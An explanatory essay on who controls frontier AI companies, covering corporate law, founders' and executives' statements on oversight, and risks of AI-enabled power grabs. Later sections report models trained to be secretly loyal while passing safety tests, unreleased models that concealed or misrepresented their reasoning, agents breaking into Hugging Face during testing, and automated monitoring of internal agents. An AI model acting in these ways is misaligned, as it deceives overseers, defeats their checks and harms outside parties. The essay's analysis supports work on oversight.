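# Trust in AI developers: who controls the companies, and the case for shared oversight

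## Who decides what an AI company does?

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The main American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet; Meta, the owner of Facebook; Microsoft; and Elon Musk's xAI. People inside these companies decide what to train, how long to test it, when to release it and who may use it. Governments regulate some of this, but *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026) argues that the most consequential decisions are still made inside the companies. Company law therefore does much to determine who makes them.

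Who controls an AI company also affects how far outsiders have to trust it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to trust someone is to leave them some discretion and accept being somewhat vulnerable to them. Past a certain point, monitoring and constraining someone more closely means trusting them less. Trusting an AI developer here means relying on someone you cannot check or replace. An outside check therefore reduces how much the public has to trust a company, and people can ask for one without thinking badly of anyone who works there.

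### Shareholders, directors and executives

Shareholders have a claim on a company's profits and usually a vote, but no right to run the business. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board of directors manages the company or directs the people who do. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware. Every other state has an equivalent rule, according to the law textbook Open Casebook.

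The board sets long-term strategy and hires and fires the senior executives, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few large matters, such as a merger. They also vote on changes to the charter, the founding document a company files with the state. A charter can change much of this arrangement and can even give the board's powers to someone else.

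The chief executive runs the company day to day with the authority the board delegates, and that authority can cover decisions about dangerous models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a version of Anthropic's safety policy under which the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether to deploy a model, then share the decision with the board before going ahead. The directors could still intervene, but they would be reversing a decision the executives had already made.

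Shareholders who dislike a release cannot order the company to cancel it, but they can replace the directors. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove a director at any time, with or without cause. If only some of the directors come up for election each year, however, shareholders need cause unless the charter provides otherwise. And if the holders of a particular group of shares elected a director, only they can remove that director without cause, so an investor who supplied most of a company's money may have no say over a director whom other shareholders elected.

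Companies that sell shares to the public also have to follow stock exchange rules. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq both require a majority of directors to be independent, according to Weil's *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026). A director does not count as independent if the company employed them within the past three years, or paid them more than $120,000 in any twelve months of that period for work other than serving on the board. Owning a large block of shares does not disqualify a director, because the rules are meant to ensure independence from management.

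### Whose interests the directors serve

A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act for someone else's benefit. Directors owe their company and its stockholders a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to put their own interests first. The duty of loyalty also forbids breaking the law for profit. But under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court will not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it was unwise. A company's charter can also exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty.

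In an ordinary company, directors may consider other people's interests only as far as doing so benefits stockholders financially, according to the law firm Cooley's note *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). A board that holds back a risky model can argue that an accident would ruin the company. That argument is weaker when the accident would harm people outside the company while stockholders kept the profit.

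Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. The affected people cannot enforce this requirement, because the directors owe them no duty. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue. In a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. If a company worth $100 billion listed, the threshold would drop from $2 billion of shares to $2 million, and many more investors could sue. A PBC must also report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its stockholders unless its own rules provide for publication.

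Delaware's courts first ruled on the duties of PBC directors on July 29, 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) describes a private PBC that needed money and took it from two existing investors. The deal would raise the investors' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued the directors who had negotiated it. When directors sell control of an ordinary company, they have to seek the best value for stockholders. The judge held that PBC directors have to balance all three sets of interests even then, and dismissed the claims. Directors who inform themselves and have no personal stake now have wide protection, however they balance those interests.

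So a PBC's board may put either safety or profit first. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports that some legal scholars also consider the PBC form nearly redundant, because the business judgment rule already protects most directors of ordinary companies who take other people into account. The form is also easy to leave. Cooley notes that since 2020, a company no longer needs a supermajority of stockholder votes to become a PBC or to stop being one.

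A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, and typically only they and the state attorney general can go to court to enforce those duties, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains. Some nonprofits, including OpenAI's parent, control a for-profit company, usually through a right to appoint its directors. This structure can put people with no duty to investors in control of a business that raises money from investors. If the nonprofit neglects its purpose, the attorney general is one of the few outsiders with legal standing to object.

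### How a minority can hold the votes

A company can issue several share classes, each with its own voting and economic rights. A supervoting share carries a larger fraction of the votes than of the company's value. Suppose a founder holds 15 of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes each, and other investors hold the remaining 85, with one vote each. The founder casts 150 of the 235 votes, or 64%, and can choose every director in an ordinary election.

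The founder could own much less and still win. If the founder's fraction of all the shares is *x*, the founder has 10*x* votes against 1 − *x* for everyone else, which is a majority whenever *x* is more than 1/11, or just over 9%. *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2019) gives the example of a company with 1,000 shares, where 91 are enough. Those 91 shares carry 910 votes, and the other 909 carry one each. American exchanges set no limit on the ratio of votes between share classes. At 20 votes a share, which Lyft and Pinterest chose when they went public, the threshold falls below 5%.

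The founder can also sell shares without losing control. In 92% of the companies with unequal voting shares that Bebchuk and Kastiel examined, the charter let holders convert supervoting shares into ordinary ones when transferring them to someone else. If the founder in the example sells five shares this way, the remaining ten carry 100 of 190 votes, or 53%. If the buyers kept ten votes a share, the founder would have only 43%.

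A charter can also let one class of shares elect a fixed number of directors. By Bebchuk and Kastiel's figures, the family that controls the New York Times Company elects 70% of its board with less than 11% of its equity. Anthropic uses the same arrangement to let a group of trustees choose most of its directors.

Such arrangements can guard against one risk while creating another. Bebchuk and Kastiel worry about a controller whom nobody can vote out and who bears only a small part of the losses from a bad decision. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* discusses work by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who fear that investors will push a company to drop its social commitments for profit, and who list unequal voting rights among a founder's possible defences. If investors cannot overrule the founder, they cannot force a founder who cares about safety to give in to that pressure,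 but they also cannot stop a reckless one.

A controlled company is a listed company in which one shareholder or group elects most of the directors. The exchanges exempt it from the rule that most directors be independent, although Weil notes that its outside directors must still meet without management.

A shareholder can also control a company without owning a majority of its shares. A guest on the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance put effective control at around 30% of the shares. One reason is that many small investors do not vote, so a large holder's share of the votes cast can exceed its share of the stock (*Shareholder Voting Power*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). If half of the other shares go unvoted, someone with 30% of the stock casts 30 of every 65 votes, or 46%.

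### Legal authority and practical power

The right to make a decision has little effect if its holder cannot use it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. It attributes the gap mainly to information.

In their model, a superior, such as a board, has probability *E* of learning enough to judge the possible projects, and a subordinate, such as the management, has probability *e*. An informed board picks the project it prefers. An uninformed board approves whatever informed managers propose, because its own pick might be worse. The managers therefore get their own choice with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If directors can judge one decision in five for themselves and managers can judge nine in ten, the managers get their choice 72% of the time, although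 the board could lawfully overrule them every time. The model assumes that the two sides' aims are not too far apart. A board that thinks its managers' aims are badly wrong has more reason to refuse a proposal, even when it can't judge the projects itself.

Overload and urgency widen the gap, and both are likely in a company that releases complicated models quickly. Closer supervision also has a drawback, because managers who expect the board to overrule them put less effort into finding good projects.

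Staff also have power because they can leave. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls employees and suppliers with large stakes in a company's future profits "superstakeholders". Ordinary shareholders can sell or complain, but superstakeholders can cripple the company by withdrawing their work or computing power. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and staff threats to resign and pressure from Microsoft helped bring him back within days. Engineers could also use this power to promote caution, by refusing to work on a model they thought unsafe. According to the chapter, owning shares in the company is likely to make them less cautious, since someone paid partly in equity gains more from a risky success than someone on a fixed salary.

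The companies also depend on whoever supplies their money and computing. Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers. Microsoft depended on OpenAI too, and its share price fell on the news of Altman's dismissal. The sums have since grown. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) cites an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of those commitments run for years. A company needs revenue to meet such commitments, so its directors would find a long pause expensive even if the charter allowed one.

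### Four questions about control

Because the law may point to one person and practice to another, it takes several questions to find out who controls an AI developer:

- Who can see what the company does?
- Who can stop it?
- Who can remove those in charge?
- Who can change these rules?

Who can see what an AI company is doing and who can stop it are separate questions, because different people often hold the two powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that independent evaluators can examine AI systems and warn about them but cannot stop anything. The power to stop a company from publishing a model's trained parameters is useful only before publication, because others can copy them afterward.

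Rosenbacke and colleagues also want evidence that a stop works. They ask for a named person, a date, a measurable number, and a stop that someone has used or tested in front of independent observers. If neither has happened, they would accept an honest statement saying so. A new institution can therefore meet this last demand before any emergency, by running a test or admitting that it hasn't. Either way, outsiders can tell whether the power to stop has been shown to work.

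The power to remove people matters because disputes recur. A committee that can block one release but cannot replace the chief executive may face the same argument over the next model, with the same executive still controlling what it hears. Each of these powers also lasts only as long as the rules that grant it. If a majority of votes can end a company's PBC status, its public purpose depends on whoever holds that majority.

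Suppose the founder with 64% of the votes is also chief executive. The founder sees everything that staff report, while the directors see what they ask for and what management chooses to show them. The directors could lawfully halt a release or dismiss the founder as chief executive, but the founder can replace them at the next election, if not sooner. The founder can outvote the other investors on most changes to the charter too, so outsiders who rely on this company have to trust one person. Adding a regulator or a public owner would change some of the answers, but the same four questions would apply to that body, which may also be hard to inspect or replace.

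## Why do AI leaders say they should not be trusted?

OpenAI's founders argued over an arrangement much like this in 2017, when OpenAI was still a small nonprofit. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have since said publicly that no company or person should control advanced AI unchecked. They have proposed different safeguards at different times, including a board that can dismiss the chief executive, government rules, and wide access to the technology.

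### What OpenAI's founders feared in 2017

In October 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman suggested to Elon Musk, later a co-founder and early funder, that releasing anything potentially dangerous should also require approval from a "Safety Board". He and Musk would be its first two members. Field describes the email, a trial exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*.

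By 2017 the founders thought they needed billions of dollars for computing, and they were negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company. Two of them, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed giving Musk 51.2% of the equity and themselves and Altman about 11% each. According to an August 2017 message from Musk's associate Shivon Zilis, their one condition was an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence. Musk could have control for two or three years, but after that power had to be spread out, whatever happened to the other founders in the meantime. Musk replied that this was "very annoying" and that they should go and start a company.

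In September Musk proposed a safeguard of his own, in an email that OpenAI (2024) later published. He would control the company at first, then lose control as the board grew to 12 or 16 people. Investors in a round dominated by Musk would appoint four directors, and ordinary shareholders would elect three. Adding anyone else would require the consent of all but one of the existing directors. Any two directors could block a newcomer, so Musk's four appointees could have stopped the expansion that was supposed to dilute his control.

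A week later Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want that control, but they said he might keep it anyway once the company made real progress. He had also argued that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They replied that a company close to AGI would matter more than any individual in it. They wanted a structure in which Musk could not become a dictator even if he chose to. Musk ended the talks the same day.

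OpenAI published these emails while Musk was suing it, and chose which ones to release. But the same message appears in the trial exhibits, so OpenAI is not the only source for its wording.

### What Altman and Amodei have said since

At a Bloomberg conference in June 2023, Altman said people should not trust him and that "no one person should be trusted here". He pointed out that he had no supervoting shares and that the board could fire him. He also wanted developers of models above a high level of capability to go through certification, external audits and safety tests, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*.

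In March 2024, a few months after his brief dismissal, Altman conceded to Lex Fridman that the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice, it didn't quite work". He called this a governance failure, while defending his own part in it. In the same interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he repeated that he did not want supervoting control. This time he emphasized the role of governments more, saying that no company should be making these decisions.

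Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a similar position on *60 Minutes* in November 2025, saying he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and people making decisions about AI (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). When the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked who had elected him and Altman, Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*). He said his discomfort was one reason he supported regulation. Congress had not passed any law requiring commercial AI developers to test their models for safety.

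In January 2026 Amodei published a 20,000-word essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". After discussing authoritarian governments, he named AI companies as "the next tier of risk" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He admitted that this was awkward to write as the head of one. His reasons included their control of large data centres and the most capable models. According to a summary by Longport, he wanted governments to start with laws that make companies disclose more, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE bill, and to add narrower rules as evidence of danger grew.

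The following month he told the Indian podcaster Nikhil Kamath that there was "a certain randomness" in who ended up leading these companies. He said power had gathered in a few hands "almost overnight, almost by accident" (quoted in Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). In the January essay, Amodei had said that he and his six co-founders would give away 80% of their wealth. That would limit their private fortunes and the political influence that comes with them, but would not give anyone outside Anthropic a say over its models.

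Altman has moved toward a different remedy. In New Delhi in February 2026, he said that concentrating AI power in one company or country would be "disastrously bad", even if it were done for safety. He wanted to put the tools in people's hands and accept some of the resulting problems, according to Rediff's *Sam Altman on AI Democratization & Power Concerns*. In April, after someone reportedly threw an incendiary device at his house, he wrote that AI had a "ring of power" dynamic that makes people do crazy things, according to PC Gamer's *'It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it'*.

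Later that month, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that either a handful of companies could control superintelligence or people could hold power in a decentralised way. He promised to work for the second outcome and wrote that AI laboratories should not make the key decisions alone. By July he was calling control by a single company one of his biggest concerns about AI, according to Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence*.

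Wide access does not give outsiders control. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day cannot inspect how OpenAI trained it, halt the next release or remove a director. OpenAI can also change the terms of access, since it keeps its most powerful models closed. *Our principles* calls for democratic decisions, but it names no body that would make them and gives no one the power to overrule the company.

### Why good intentions are not enough

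Both men say that people outside the companies have a stake in their decisions. Shareholders and employees chose to get involved with the companies, but someone who loses a job to AI, or dies in an attack that AI made easier, may never have agreed to any involvement. Altman said in 2023 that the governance of the technology belongs to humanity as a whole. Amodei conceded in his answer to Cooper that nobody gave him or Altman authority over the public.

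Competition can also distort the judgement of well-meaning people. Amodei has spoken of "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", and says Anthropic makes things harder for itself by doing more safety work than its rivals. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, wrote that the organisation constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most. Quartz concluded from Amodei's January essay that the prize is too large for anyone in the race to be trusted to slow it down.

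In the 2017 emails, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had let the prospect of money two or three years away drive their decisions. They had not pushed on control because they thought their equity was good enough, and they had also kept quiet for fear of losing Musk and Altman as partners. They worried about an AI dictatorship more than most people did, yet they nearly accepted terms that they thought could produce one.

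A leader's character is hard to verify, even for colleagues. Brockman and Sutskever had worked with Altman for almost two years when they told him that they could not fully trust his judgement. They wrote that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed and that they did not understand what was driving him. They had a similar difficulty with Musk, who said he hated being a chief executive but insisted on having the title. If people in the same negotiations could not work out what either man wanted, the public has little hope of doing so from interviews.

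A correct judgement of someone's character can go out of date, because people change their minds and companies change their leaders. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and Sutskever left the company in 2024, so two of the four men in the 2017 correspondence are gone. Because of this risk, the demand reported by Zilis was supposed to hold regardless of what happened to the founders. *Our principles*, by contrast, says that OpenAI may change its principles and will explain when and why, so the public would know about a change but could not prevent it.

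None of these arguments depends on anyone being dishonest. They apply equally to careful and reckless chief executives, although a reckless one would do more damage.

### Warning, lobbying or marketing?

Chief executives who ask for outside control may have more than one motive. They may sincerely think their companies are dangerous. They may be willing to slow down only if a rule makes their rivals slow down too. They may want regulation that hurts competitors more than their own companies. Or they may want a reputation for responsibility, which attracts customers and staff.

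The second motive explains why a sincere person might keep building what he warns about. Two companies might both prefer that each spend six more months on testing. But if only one waits, the other takes its customers, and the world is little safer. Each may therefore keep racing while sincerely asking for a law that would slow them both. A company's failure to stop on its own is thus weak evidence that its leader is insincere, but opposing a workable rule that binds everyone would be much stronger evidence.

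The critics have a good case for the third motive. Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes its own regulation to protect established companies instead of the public. Amodei's June 2026 policy essay called for federal power to block models that fail independent safety tests. In *Anthropic Armageddon* (Washington Examiner, 2026), regulatory adviser Eric Miller argues that only rich companies could afford the tests and the staff to comply. He compares the proposal to letting the makers of branded drugs design the approval process for generic ones.

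Fixed costs strengthen his argument. If a required test cost $10 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the test, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, would have even more trouble. Since nobody can recall downloaded copies, a regulator might reasonably set stricter requirements for open-weight models before release, which would help companies that sell only closed ones. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that Anthropic had never released an open-weight model as of August 2026, and that Chinese open-weight models are far cheaper to run.

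Yann LeCun made this accusation while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which had published open-weight models. After Anthropic said in November 2025 that it had stopped a largely automated cyberattack, LeCun wrote that the company was scaring people with "dubious studies" to get open models regulated out of existence.

There is also a safety argument against limiting frontier AI to a few companies. Konwinski (2026) argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that medicine and aviation improved because many capable people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. If only a few companies' employees can study the most capable models, fewer people will catch errors in them. On this view, if warnings about concentrated power lead to a licensing system, they could make the concentration worse.

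Altman replied in 2023 that he did not want heavy regulation of small start-ups, or of open-source models below a very high threshold of capability. He called the capture charge intellectually dishonest. Such an exemption answers much of Miller's argument about costs, since a company that can pay to train a frontier model can probably pay to test it. But if the threshold stays fixed as models get cheaper to train, the rules will eventually cover small developers too, and large companies would have a reason to oppose raising it.

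Amodei's reply, that warning about risks is "not in our commercial interest" and is poor marketing, is hard to accept as it stands. He told *Fortune* in January 2026 that "businesses value trust and reliability", and CBS News reported that businesses supply about 80% of Anthropic's revenue. A bank choosing a supplier may well prefer the company that talks most about what could go wrong. Calling a model dangerous also suggests to customers that it is powerful.

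Amodei's spending and lobbying are better evidence of his motives than his explanations. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political committee that supports AI regulation and opposes committees backed by investors in OpenAI. A sincere advocate might do that, but so might a company seeking favourable rules. In 2025, Amodei also publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, though a company that wanted only a good reputation could have kept quiet.

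Anthropic suffered more obvious harm in early 2026, when it refused to drop limits on how the US government could use its models. CBS News' *Full interview* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, which restricts military contractors from doing business with it. Amodei has also said that delaying releases for safety cost the company several hundred million dollars, but outsiders could not check that figure without its internal records.

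These sacrifices count against the idea that Anthropic's principles are only branding. But in each case Anthropic kept the decision for itself, and the leaders argue that this kind of discretion needs a check. It would be better evidence if a company, before any law required it, gave an outside body the power to stop a release and then obeyed when the body used that power.

Altman's record is harder to interpret because his emphasis has shifted. He asked for certification in 2023. In August 2026 he warned that frightened people would trade away too much liberty for safety, which SiliconANGLE took as disagreement with Amodei's calls for more regulation. Less than two weeks later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, he said that progress on safety would probably set the pace of releases from then on (Axios, *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026).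 He may simply have learned from the break-in. OpenAI's positions on particular bills, and whether it holds models back, would be more informative than another interview.

The case for oversight should not depend on knowing whether Altman and Amodei are sincere. If they are, two well-informed people think their companies need outside control. If they are seeking an advantage, they are showing why the public shouldn't rely on their good intentions. The companies need a check either way, but the possibility that their leaders are seeking an advantage is a strong reason not to let the companies design it.

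### How far the public trusts the companies

Many Americans had already reached a similar view. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults how much confidence they had in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Its report, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), found that 59% had little or no confidence, as did 55% of the 1,013 AI experts Pew surveyed separately.

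The question covered every American company that develops or uses AI, so the answers may partly reflect feelings about employers, banks or social media. The answers also predate most of the statements and incidents described here. Pew also found that 62% of the public had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, so people who want someone to check the companies may not trust the government to do it.

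## How could control of AI become power over everyone else?

When Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk in 2017, they worried that whoever controlled the most capable AI might no longer have to answer to anybody. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed that worry into a detailed argument in a 2025 report, *AI-Enabled Coups*. Davidson, who studies AI strategy at the research institute Forethought, also discusses the argument in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025).

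The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who seizes or abuses power has needed many other people to cooperate, and sufficiently capable AI could do those people's work.
2. If AI speeds up AI research, a developer that is slightly ahead could end up far ahead.
3. The developer could use its strongest models internally before anyone outside knew what they could do.
4. A few people, or even one, could therefore hold abilities that nobody else could match, and could use them without anyone's consent.

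Turning control of AI into power over everyone else would take only one person who is willing to do it and in control at the wrong time. That person could be a head of state as easily as the head of a company.

### Replacing the people who can refuse

Rulers depend on soldiers to follow orders, officials to collect taxes and police to make arrests. Any of them can refuse, work slowly, leak plans or desert. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because troops and commanders balked at storming the Russian parliament building. If AI systems that obeyed only the plotters had driven the tanks, fewer people would have been in a position to refuse.

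The same reasoning applies inside an AI company. Threats to resign, like those that helped bring Altman back in 2023, work only while the company needs its staff. As AI takes over more of the research, employees lose this informal power, which no charter protects.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors. Political or military leaders could replace human personnel with AI systems loyal to them alone. Someone inside an AI developer could train models to be secretly loyal to that person. These models would pass safety tests, then serve that person once an army or ministry relied on them. A small group could also have exclusive access to AI far better than everyone else's at strategy, weapons design, persuasion and hacking, and use it to build power until nobody could stop them.

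AI companies have no soldiers, but a company could get around this by supplying the armed forces with models that were secretly loyal to it. A government that discovered the plan early could probably stop it by arresting executives or cutting the power to a data centre, so much depends on how soon outsiders would find out.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an estimate Anthropic published in September 2026 of how far AI is replacing people in its AI research and development. The company graded the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August, its model Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90% of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any part of it.

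About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automated monitors check every action before an agent carries it out. Other software reviews the records afterward and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a human. In an ordinary organisation, someone who wanted to misuse 30,000 workers would have to instruct people who might object or call a journalist. On this platform, the instructions go to software, and the company controls both that software and the software that does most of the monitoring.

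These figures cover research and engineering at one company, which compiled them from its own records. They are good evidence that AI can take over skilled office work quickly. They are much weaker evidence about soldiers or police, because replacing those workers would also require robots and a government willing to deploy the robots.

### How three months can become thirty

Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B, and both improve their models at the same pace. A then builds a model that makes its research ten times as fast. B needs another three months to build an equivalent. In that time, A makes as much progress as it previously would have made in 30 months.

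If B's research then speeds up just as much, B can reach A's current position in three more months, so A's lead in time has not grown. But A's staff are now using models that are two and a half years ahead of B's, measured at the old pace of progress. Whether this gives someone power over everyone else depends on what they could do with such models in three months.

B may also speed up before it catches up, perhaps by using models it buys from others. If B's research already runs twice as fast as before, it reaches A's starting point in six weeks, and A gains 15 months instead of 30. In general, if A's research runs *m* times as fast as before and B's runs *r* times as fast, an initial lead of *L* months becomes *L* × *m*/*r*. Leaks, staff who change jobs, and rivals who train their models on A's outputs also shorten the lead.

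A tenfold speed-up is difficult to reach because the slowest part of the work limits the whole. If AI did 90% of the research instantly and people did the other 10% at their old speed, research would go ten times as fast. Applying the same formula to the 26% that Claude led in August, treated as a share of working time, gives 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35. This estimate leaves out Claude's help with most of the remaining work, so the real speed-up could be larger.

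Research also needs experiments, and a company with ten times as many AI researchers does not have ten times as many chips to run experiments on. Large training runs take weeks or months. People need time to check results they did not produce, and discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. But the multiplier may grow if each improved model speeds up work on the next one, so A's pace could still be rising while B is catching up.

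Anthropic's own figure is far below ten. In an August 2026 risk report, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). With a multiplier below two, a three-month lead grows to less than six months.

Outsiders have reason to be cautious about such estimates. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. It also faulted Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially well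 before AI automated all of it. Claude's lack of full autonomy is therefore less reassuring than it first appears.

Public tests can't settle the matter either. One benchmark, CORE-Bench, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score fifteen months later. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that benchmarks do not show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that direct evidence has to come from inside the developers. That speedup is the most important number in the argument, and only the companies can measure it.

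The thirty-month figure is a calculation about a possible future, but it is worth taking seriously because the share of work that Claude led rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

### Models that only insiders have used

Anthropic disclosed in the August report that it had a model, "Model 2", that it did not plan to release. Staff were using it heavily for coding, work by AI agents and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company described it as one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to sell. It was noticeably better at many internal tasks, although the improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year.

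Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. He suggests several legitimate reasons for holding Model 2 back. It might be too specialised to sell or too dangerous to release, or Anthropic might not want to help others build faster. Any of these reasons would leave Anthropic as the only company with the model, even if its intentions are good.

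The report also shows how late the public learns of such things. It covered events up to July 15 and came out on August 14. A month's delay matters little at the normal pace of research, but if research moved ten times faster, the report would have missed ten months' worth of normal progress by the time it was published.

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported, based on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, that OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that researchers had not found reliable ways to control the models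 in internal tests, and that some of the systems concealed their reasoning or gave misleading explanations of it.

The sources were anonymous, but public results support part of what they said. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood since 1859. An unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results. These results leave little doubt that the companies have stronger models than they sell. The accounts of how badly those models behave are harder for outsiders to confirm.

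If the accounts are right, they complicate the argument about power, because a chief executive can't rule through a model that deceives its supervisors. Such a model also endangers the chief executive. Making models more obedient reduces that danger, but it also makes them more useful to anyone who wants to misuse them, unless the developer trains them to refuse certain orders even from the people in charge.

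Limiting a dangerous model to internal use involves a similar trade-off, because it keeps the model away from criminals but also creates the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow or hold back releases even at a commercial cost. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Delaying or withholding a release does not give outsiders a say over what staff do with the model in the meantime.

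### Would many developers be enough?

The main counterargument is that no one can dominate a world in which many others have similar AI. Developers watch each other, and an army or a newspaper can test its own AI to learn what a rival's might do. Open-weight models extend this protection to those who can't afford to train a frontier model.

On July 24, 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies made that case in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by August 3. The campaign was a response to the success of Kimi K3, a cheap Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The Trump administration was considering action against open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support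 of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google joined within days, even though they sell mostly closed models. Anthropic did not join.

The signatories make a serious argument about power as well as a commercial one. An organisation that runs its own copy of a model does not depend on a supplier that can raise prices or withdraw access. Outsiders can look for flaws that a closed developer might miss or hide. If everyone relies on a few closed models, one theft or failure can harm everyone at once. The signatories admit that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

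Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A victim that could use only closed models would have had to ask permission from a small group of suppliers that included OpenAI.

For this protection to work, open models have to stay close to the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, a gap in ability about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in hacking and related skills in October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven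 months in that field, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged the open model GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025.

Those delays are short, and at the present pace they are good evidence against domination by one company. But the comparisons include only closed models that the evaluators could test. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a rival model four months behind the public version is seven months behind what the company's own staff are using. A short delay protects least when AI speeds up only one company's research, which is the situation the argument is about. If that research became ten times as fast, the company would make nearly six years of progress, at the earlier pace, in seven months.

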